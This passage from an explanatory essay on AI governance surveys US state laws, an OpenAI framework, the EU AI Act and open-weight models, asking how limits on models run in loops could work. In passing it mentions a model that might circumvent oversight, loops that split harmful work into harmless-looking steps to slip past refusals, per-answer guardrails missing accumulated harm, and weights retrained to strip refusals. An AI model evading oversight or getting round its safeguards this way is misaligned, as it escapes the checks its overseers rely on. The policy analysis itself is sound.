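Three US states have laws that make such promises harder to abandon. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to TensorFeed's summary. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a halting rule in a company's framework becomes a legal duty. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The New York law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the Illinois law requires annual independent audits from 2028.

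All three laws bind the company that develops the model, and none limits how often anyone may call it. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers only the total used for training, including any later fine-tuning. A small company that runs someone else's model in an endless loop has no duties under these laws. Anthropic was both developer and operator when Carlini built the compiler, so the laws could apply to a dangerous version of that experiment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might circumvent oversight.

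How these rules define serious harm also matters for loops. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. A thousand separate incidents that each caused $2 million in damage would total $2 billion without any of them reaching the threshold. A legal threshold applied to each incident can miss accumulated harm, just as a guardrail that checks each answer separately can.

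The EU AI Act covers more of the chain. It regulates providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most capable ones. For uses it classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, it also regulates the companies that build the systems and the organizations that use them. The builder must make it possible for a person to interrupt the system, and the organization using it must assign someone to oversee it. These rules come closest to regulating the caller, but they apply only to the listed uses. The Act also bans predicting that a particular person will commit a crime based solely on profiling. That ban doesn't cover forecasts of where crime will happen, so it would not have applied to PredPol's maps.

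In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed that governments require developers, hosting companies, users and organizations that deploy AI to each secure the systems they control. The proposal is about cybersecurity, but the same division would suit limits on loops, because the developer knows most about what the model can do, the hosting company can count the calls, and only the operator knows what the loop is for.

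### Models that anyone can download

Most of these limits depend on a company that hosts the model or an operator willing to accept them. If someone downloads a model's weights and runs it on their own computers, they control the caller, the memory, the score and the stopping rule. They can delete any cap in the software, and no company can halt the job. The only remaining limits are the law, the cost of hardware and electricity, and what the model can do.

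This is the strongest argument for limiting the model as well as the loop. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or withhold the weights. Results from the weaker models in the compiler experiment suggest that limiting a model's abilities can work even if the model runs forever.

But limits inside the model have serious weaknesses. A model has to recognize a harmful request to refuse it, which is harder when a loop divides the work into steps that look harmless. People who have the weights can also train the model further to remove its refusals and teach it some of what the developer left out. Much of what makes a model dangerous, such as skill at finding flaws in software, also makes it useful to people who fix those flaws.

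Mistakes in setting limits are easier to correct when a company hosts the model, because it can lower a cap or withdraw the model if a loop turns out to be dangerous. Developers can't recall weights that people have already copied, so they have to judge before release what the model could do in loops that nobody has built yet.
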